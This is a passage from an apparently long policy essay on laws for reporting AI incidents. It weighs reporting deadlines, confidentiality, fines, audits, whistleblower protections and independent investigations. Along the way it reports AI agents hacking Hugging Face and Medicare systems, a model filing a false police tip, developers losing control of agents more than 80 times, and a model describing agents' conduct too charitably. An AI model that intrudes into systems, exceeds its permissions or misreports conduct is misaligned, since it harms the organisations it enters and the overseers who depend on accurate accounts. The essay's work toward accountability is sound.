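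Under the bill, the Commerce Department would consult developers and outside experts before deciding which models to cover. Developers know the most about how their models fail, but they also gain the most from a narrow rule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would have CISA decide which models and incidents to cover. This would take the decision away from companies, but it could be slow, since CISA's rule on ordinary cyber incidents is overdue.

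### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI wants developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing. It would define these as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Constantin. The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions fit this definition. A hacker's theft of model weights doesn't, and neither do the visa applications filed by Anthropic's model, because the model didn't have to bypass any security controls to file them.

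OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, so its change of mind attracted some suspicion. An expert cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that tougher rules could hold back competitors and help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. OpenAI has already paid for some of these safeguards, which it said caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and smaller companies may find them harder to afford.

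These motives are plausible, but they don't make the proposal bad. Monitoring is its most useful part, because a duty to report does little about incidents that nobody looks for. The definition is weaker because it closely matches the incidents OpenAI had just had and leaves out several other kinds a regulator would want to know about.

OpenAI published its request on 21 August, nine days after it recorded the Medicare intrusion and 20 days before it told the Australian government. Under the definition OpenAI proposed, SB 53 would have required it to report the intrusion within a week of publishing the request. The staff who wrote the request may not have known about the intrusion.

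### When the clock starts

Suppose a model breaks into a parcel company's server during a test on 1 March, and the developer has 72 hours to report it. The table shows how the due date changes depending on when the 72 hours begin.

| The clock starts when | Start | Report due | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitoring tool raises an alert | 10 March | 13 March | 12 days |
| An engineer has good reason to believe that the server was real | 12 March | 15 March | 14 days |
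| Investigators confirm the break-in | 26 March | 29 March | 28 days |
| Executives conclude that the incident was serious | 30 April | 3 May | 63 days |

When the time limit starts matters more here than how long it is. If it starts with the engineer's belief, extending it from 72 hours to 15 days delays the report by 12 days. Keeping it at 72 hours but starting it with the executives' conclusion delays the report by 49 days. The executives can also postpone that conclusion by choosing when to meet, which is the weakness of the SEC's Item 1.05.

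Starting the clock at the first alert would gain only two days in this example, and developers would have to report many false alarms. Starting it at reasonable belief, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does, is probably the best compromise. If the clock started only when the developer knew for certain, staff could delay it by not asking questions. Under a reasonable-belief standard, an investigator can judge what a sensible person would have concluded from the logs.

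The bill would also require developers to state when they discovered the incident, though a developer might still give a false date. The SEC dropped this requirement from its own rule.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten the time an incident goes unnoticed. In July, an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew, so even a 72-hour limit would have made little difference, whereas compulsory monitoring might have led to earlier detection.

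### One full report or several short ones

If a law required a single complete report, the developer in the example would have a good excuse to wait at least until 26 March, when its investigators confirmed the break-in. A short early notice would let the developer tell the parcel company on 15 March which server the model seemed to have entered and how. The parcel company could then start fixing the weakness 11 days sooner.

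Wei and Heim think reporting in phases may suit severe AI incidents, because an early notice lets officials decide whether to respond while the developer investigates. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so the rule has to allow honest corrections. The AI Incident Reporting Act would direct the Commerce Department to design its requirements for cases where the facts are incomplete.

It would also require updates when important new information emerges. Under SB 53, updates are optional, so a developer could send a vague first notice and never add to it. The first notice provides an early warning, but the later reports contain most of what other developers could learn from.

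### Whom the developer tells

A confidential report avoids much of the damage that investors and customers can do. In the earlier example, public disclosure cost $1 billion and exposure by outsiders cost $4 billion, so concealment paid if the chance of discovery was below 25%. If a confidential report cost $0.1 billion, concealment would pay only if that chance was below 2.5%.

Confidential reports can still leak. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if it involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise. If each of the ten had an independent 2% chance of leaking the news, the chance of a leak would be about 18%, which would put the expected cost of reporting at about $0.26 billion and the break-even chance at about 7%. That is still far below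 25%, so even imperfect confidentiality makes honest reporting much more attractive.

The recipient's other powers matter too. According to Roll Call, the Commerce Department issued the June order that took two Anthropic models offline after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around one model's safeguards. The AI Incident Reporting Act would send developers' reports to the same department. The bill would stop the government from using a report to regulate the developer, but would still let agencies use it to respond to a national security risk. A developer could reasonably fear that reporting an incident would lead to another such order.

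Choosing a recipient that can't punish anyone can reduce that fear. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a system that lets aviation workers report safety problems. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. But only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system that NASA runs for railways, so an independent recipient is not enough to make companies take part. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, partly because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

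Developers can also warn one another. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement, and it evidently didn't prompt Anthropic to search its records before OpenAI's public announcement in July. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, notes that voluntary exchanges with governments depend on both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. Such exchanges can supplement a duty to report, but a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

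The AI Incident Reporting Act doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered, so the parcel company would hear about the break-in only if an official or the developer chose to tell it. The Californian and EU rules have the same gap. A duty to warn the systems' owner directly would close it, and the Australian government could include one in the AI safety law it plans for 2027. Given the Medicare case, the government might also want agencies to check their inboxes more than once a day.

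### Incidents that developers can't see

A reporting duty on developers also misses incidents they can't see. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, and the company that trained it has no record of what it does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting.

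Victims and users could provide some of those reports, but they may not think to tell a government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. So a regulator would need reports from the companies that sell services built on AI models as well as from the developers.

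More sources of reports could also cause more confusion. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Wei and Heim point to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center as a simpler model. It takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies through a single contact point and forwards each one to the right agency.

### Telling the victim first and the public later

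In staged disclosure, different recipients learn about an incident at different times. In the parcel company's case, a rule could set these dates:

| Date | Recipient | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | The parcel company and the regulator | Which server the model entered, and how |
| 29 March | The parcel company and the regulator | What the investigation has confirmed, including what the model took |
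| 30 April | Other developers, through the regulator | The technical cause |
| 13 June | The public | What happened, when the developer knew and whom it told |

Public disclosure is due 90 days after the first notice, the same period that Project Zero gives software makers to fix a flaw. The victim gets an early warning, and the developer can't use an unfinished investigation to delay disclosure indefinitely.

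The main objection to confidentiality is that it protects companies from scrutiny they deserve. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether the companies were following their own safety commitments. Confidential reports would help some lawmakers, but customers would still be unable to avoid careless developers. Victims seeking compensation might also lack the evidence they needed, since a candid report could help them prove their case, which is why developers fear writing one.

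Confidentiality could also leave other incidents undiscovered. A regulator could privately urge developers to search their records, but developers would find a private request easier to ignore than questions from journalists and customers.

A fixed publication date answers much of this objection, but it restores some of the cost that confidentiality removed. Suppose the public report costs the developer $0.5 billion in June instead of $1 billion in March, because by then the developer has repaired the damage and can show that it warned the victim. The break-even chance of discovery is then at least 12.5%, compared with 25% for immediate publication and 2.5% for a report that stays secret. A government that wants the public to know must therefore accept a stronger motive to conceal than secrecy would create, or make concealment riskier.

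Staged disclosure is also harder to apply to a listed developer. If the incident is material to investors, Item 1.05 may require a public filing long before June. If it isn't, executives would know about it three months before shareholders, and might sell shares in the meantime, as officers at companies that withheld cyberattacks appear to have done. A rule could reduce that risk by banning anyone who knew about the incident from trading until the public report.

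## Making concealment riskier and reporting safer

A duty to report works only if concealment becomes riskier or reporting becomes safer. Large fines help, but raising the chance of discovery usually helps more. That chance depends on whether records survive, who can inspect them, and whether staff can speak up without losing their jobs. Protecting companies that report promptly can also help, though too much protection would excuse carelessness.

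### What a fine can do

The invented company worth $100 billion would lose $1 billion by announcing an incident and $4 billion if outsiders exposed it, so without a fine its break-even chance of discovery is 25%. Now suppose that the company has an annual turnover of $50 billion and faces a fine of 3% of it, the EU's maximum. The fine adds $1.5 billion to the cost of exposure, and the break-even chance becomes:

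1 / (4 + 1.5) = 0.18

| Fine | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| $1 million | 24.99% |
| $10 million | 24.94% |
| $1.5 billion | 18% |
| $6 billion | 10% |
| $16 billion | 5% |

Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Neither sum would have deterred a company this large, so the cut made almost no difference to it.

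Raising the chance of discovery deters concealment more than raising the fine by the same proportion, because the fine is only part of what a company loses when outsiders expose it. Suppose the company faces the $1.5 billion fine and expects a 10% chance of discovery. Concealment costs it $0.55 billion on average (10% of the $5.5 billion it would lose if exposed), so it stays silent. Doubling the fine raises that average to $0.7 billion, still less than the $1 billion cost of disclosure. Doubling the chance of discovery instead raises it to $1.1 billion, so the company does better to report.

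Authorities also have to prove that the company knew about the incident, which is hard if the company claims it never noticed. If they could prove concealment in only half of the cases that came to light, the expected fine in those cases would fall from $1.5 billion to $0.75 billion, and the break-even chance would rise from 18% to 21%.

### Records and audits

Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short for AI developers. Anthropic discovered one January intrusion in August, and under a 90-day limit it would have deleted the transcript before anyone looked. A rule could require developers to keep test records for at least a year, though keeping users' private conversations that long would be harder to justify.

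Whether a company withheld an incident depends on what its staff knew, and transcripts record only what the model did. An auditor looking for concealed incidents should therefore start with the alerts from monitoring tools and the messages in which staff decided how to respond. These are also far fewer than the hundreds of millions of transcripts a developer may hold. At OpenAI, such an audit in early July might have found the 27 June alert and the staff's decision to let the test continue.

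Audits are also more practical for AI than for ordinary breaches. Laube and Böhme's model implied that a German regulator might have to audit tens of thousands of companies, but an agency could visit every large AI developer each year.

Six companies promised audits in the White House accord of September 2026, which Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each agreed to work with an independent external auditor, who would assess whether the company's internal controls were working. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

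This could expose an incident that staff had hidden from their own board. It would be less effective if the board itself preferred silence, because the reports go to a board committee. The accord is also voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Its text suggests that lawmakers might eventually turn the steps into law. SB 53 could have done so in California, but lawmakers removed its provision on third-party audits before passing the bill.

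For audits to deter concealment, auditors would need a duty to tell a regulator about any reportable incident that the company had not disclosed. The regulator might also have to choose the auditor, since an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason not to search thoroughly.

### Victims and watchdogs

Victims can expose an incident only if they notice it, and some of the organisations that Claude entered hadn't noticed. But even a victim who can't identify the intruder can help. If Hugging Face had told a regulator that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, the regulator could have asked each large developer whether the agent was its own. A developer that knew the agent was its own would have had to admit it or lie, and a lie is much easier to punish than silence. One that didn't know would have had a reason to check. This wouldn't work for an agent running on an open model.

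Watchdog groups can check a developer's conduct against its public promises. In September 2026, the non-profit Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework commits it to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but the Midas Project found no such tiers in the documents for OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

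The group could make this accusation because the framework and the model documents were public. It had no similar way to find an incident that OpenAI had recorded internally but not disclosed. Watchdogs would find more concealed incidents if regulators published the number each developer reported, since they could question developers that reported unusually few.

Several weak sources of discovery can still add up. If audits, victims, watchdogs and staff each had an independent 10% chance of exposing an incident, the chance that at least one of them did so would be:

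1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

That is enough to make disclosure the cheaper choice for the invented company even without a fine. With the $1.5 billion fine, any two of the four sources would be just enough, at 19%. In practice the sources aren't independent, because a company that deceives its auditor will probably try to silence its staff too.

### Whom California protects for speaking up

Staff usually know about an incident before any outsider does. In the earlier example, fifteen people each had a 2% chance of telling an outsider, which gave a 26% chance of a leak. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of a leak would rise to 54%.

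SB 53 adds to California's existing law on whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger at work). It treats "covered employees" differently from everyone else. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The table follows the analysis in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| Who reports | The developer broke the law, for instance by not reporting a critical safety incident | A catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
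|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected if the danger to the public is specific and substantial |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Not protected |

Critics think this is too narrow. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and officers, but lawmakers removed those groups in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The San Francisco Public Press compared the law with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone. Developers often hire contractors to test their models, so some of the people most likely to see an incident have the least protection.

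The statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, preserves the right of employees outside critical safety roles to report violations of SB 53, so the newspaper overstated the limit when it wrote that only employees in those roles qualify. An engineer in another role who reasonably believes that the company failed to report a critical safety incident is therefore protected when telling the authorities.

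That right is only as broad as the law's definition of an incident. California decided that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't qualify, so a developer that kept quiet about a similar one wouldn't violate any reporting duty. An ordinary engineer who reported it would have no protection under this provision. A covered employee would have to show a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines very narrowly. Widening the list of reportable incidents would protect more whistleblowers without changing the whistleblower rules.

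Protection also depends on who receives the report. The law protects reports to the government, to managers and to colleagues with authority to investigate. It doesn't list journalists, who revealed the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors receive a quarterly summary of the reports, excluding any that accuse them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A channel like this might have carried the early warnings at OpenAI to the leaders who hadn't heard them. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

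The penalties for retaliation are weak. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a large developer. Employees can also sue, and Greenberg Traurig expects that they could recover damages and lawyers' fees. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the remedies are ambiguous and will lead to long, expensive litigation.

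SB 53 also does not address the threat that may worry staff most, the loss of their shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The threat of losing millions of dollars in shares deters an employee from speaking out far more than a $10,000 fine deters an employer from misconduct.

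Developers worried that broader protection would expose trade secrets and encourage unfair accusations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that the bill's supporters took those concerns seriously. The concern about secrets is much weaker for reports to the attorney general, whose office can keep technical details confidential, than it would be if the law protected leaks to newspapers, where it would be reasonable.

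### The METR and Redwood investigation

Auditors and whistleblowers can reveal that an incident happened, but someone still has to find out why. On 29 July 2026, eight days after announcing its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

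| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Period examined | 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, one of which OpenAI asked them to add |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Main model involved | No access; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
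| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

Within these terms, the investigators established which models took part, the order of events and the scale of the attack. To check how complete their evidence was, they took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded from this that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

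That result depended on repeat visits. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, and the investigators had about 285 transcripts to work with on the first two visits. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 for the third, including some they had already seen. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth.

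The investigators also handled redactions sensibly. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gives readers the investigators' word on whether the missing material matters, even though they can't see it.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. The investigators had too little time to read the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They found that it made errors and tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably. They also admitted that worries about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their main conclusions.

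The investigation's scope also excluded how OpenAI discovered, investigated and responded to the intrusion. The report therefore doesn't establish when OpenAI's staff first suspected their own models or whether anyone delayed telling Hugging Face. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's account for this timeline.

### An investigator that doesn't need an invitation

Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong argued against calling the work independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. One proposed that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently severe incidents and give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates air accidents in the US.

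The NTSB can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over records. It can't fine anyone, and litigants can't use its conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore have to cooperate, but doing so is less risky than cooperating with a prosecutor.

California's dealings with OpenAI suggest why this combination is useful. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI under state unfair competition and nuisance laws.

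He accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The company allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). METR had received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts in under three weeks, although it had no legal powers.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because no court has ruled on the accusation and Bonta's request for details of every incident known to OpenAI was much broader than METR's seven questions. But Bonta, unlike METR, could sue OpenAI, so the company's lawyers had a good reason to give him as little as possible. An investigator who could demand evidence but not punish the company might get the records without having to be invited.

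METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The six-day investigation used about $300 of computing for each transcript, and future incidents may be larger.

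Such a body would also have to choose its cases. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May 2026. OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If the body investigated three or four of the worst incidents a year, it would leave most incidents to the developers.

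Compulsory access could also lead companies to write less down, as breached companies did when courts weakened legal privilege. Keeping the investigator's conclusions out of lawsuits would remove part of that motive. Because some of it would remain, the law could also require developers to record alerts and staff decisions about them.

### What aviation can teach

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, gives individuals an incentive to report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years. NASA removes names and other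 identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

The system's two million reports suggest that aviation workers trust it. We can't tell from them how many accidents it prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's reporting systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Few people would blame a pilot for hitting a bird, though, so people probably report their own mistakes less often.

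The same study illustrates the value of several sources. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that came from others. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, technicians and flight attendants. An AI regulator could likewise have separate channels for engineers, contractors and outside testers.

Anonymity would protect companies less well than it protects pilots. A report from an unnamed pilot could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of people, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Rivals could often guess the company from the kind of test its report described. The aviation bargain is therefore better suited to protecting AI developers' employees, who number in the thousands. An engineer who set up a test badly could report the result without fear of dismissal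 if the law also stopped the employer from trying to identify the source.

A safe harbour (legal protection for a company that reports) also can't persuade companies to come forward unless they would otherwise face a serious penalty. A suspended licence can end a pilot's income, so immunity from suspension is a strong reason to report. California could offer an AI developer immunity from SB 53's fine, but that would save the developer at most $1 million per violation, while disclosing the incident might cost it $1 billion.

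### Safe harbours and negligence

A safe harbour lowers the cost of disclosure. Suppose $0.2 billion of the invented company's $1 billion loss comes from opponents using its report against it in court. If the law forbade this use of the report, the break-even chance with a $1.5 billion fine would fall from 18% to about 15%.

Full immunity for the incident would make reporting even safer, but could also make incidents more common. Suppose that $50 million of precautions a year would cut the annual chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. If an incident costs the company $1 billion, the precautions save it $100 million a year on average and are worth buying. If immunity cuts the company's cost to $400 million and leaves victims to bear the other $600 million, the precautions save the company only $40 million a year, and it does better to skip them.

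A safer rule would stop opponents from using the report as evidence in court, but let them prove negligence from logs, emails and testimony that exist independently of it. The company would still have to compensate its victims. The protection would be imperfect, because opponents could learn from the report where to look for other evidence.

Without such protection, candour can hurt a company. In his lawsuit, the attorney general uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control to argue that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". He was entitled to use it, and OpenAI made the admission during an investigation instead of volunteering it. But another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count losses of control.

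Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People who fear a fine won't volunteer information to the agency that imposes it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals. For AI, developers could report near misses to an agency that can't punish anyone, and actual harm to a regulator that can impose fines. Both kinds of report would be mandatory, and a developer that reported late or left out important facts it knew would lose its protection from punishment.

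The rule also has to deal with companies that have already missed the deadline. Suppose a late report brings the same $1.5 billion fine as exposure by outsiders. Reporting late then costs the company $2.5 billion, while staying silent costs $5.5 billion if the incident is discovered, so the company keeps hiding it unless the chance of discovery is above 45%. If the fine for a late but voluntary report were only $0.25 billion, that threshold would fall to about 23%, and reporting on time would still be cheaper. The lower fine should end once a regulator or journalist has started asking about the incident. Otherwise, companies could safely wait to see whether anyone noticed.
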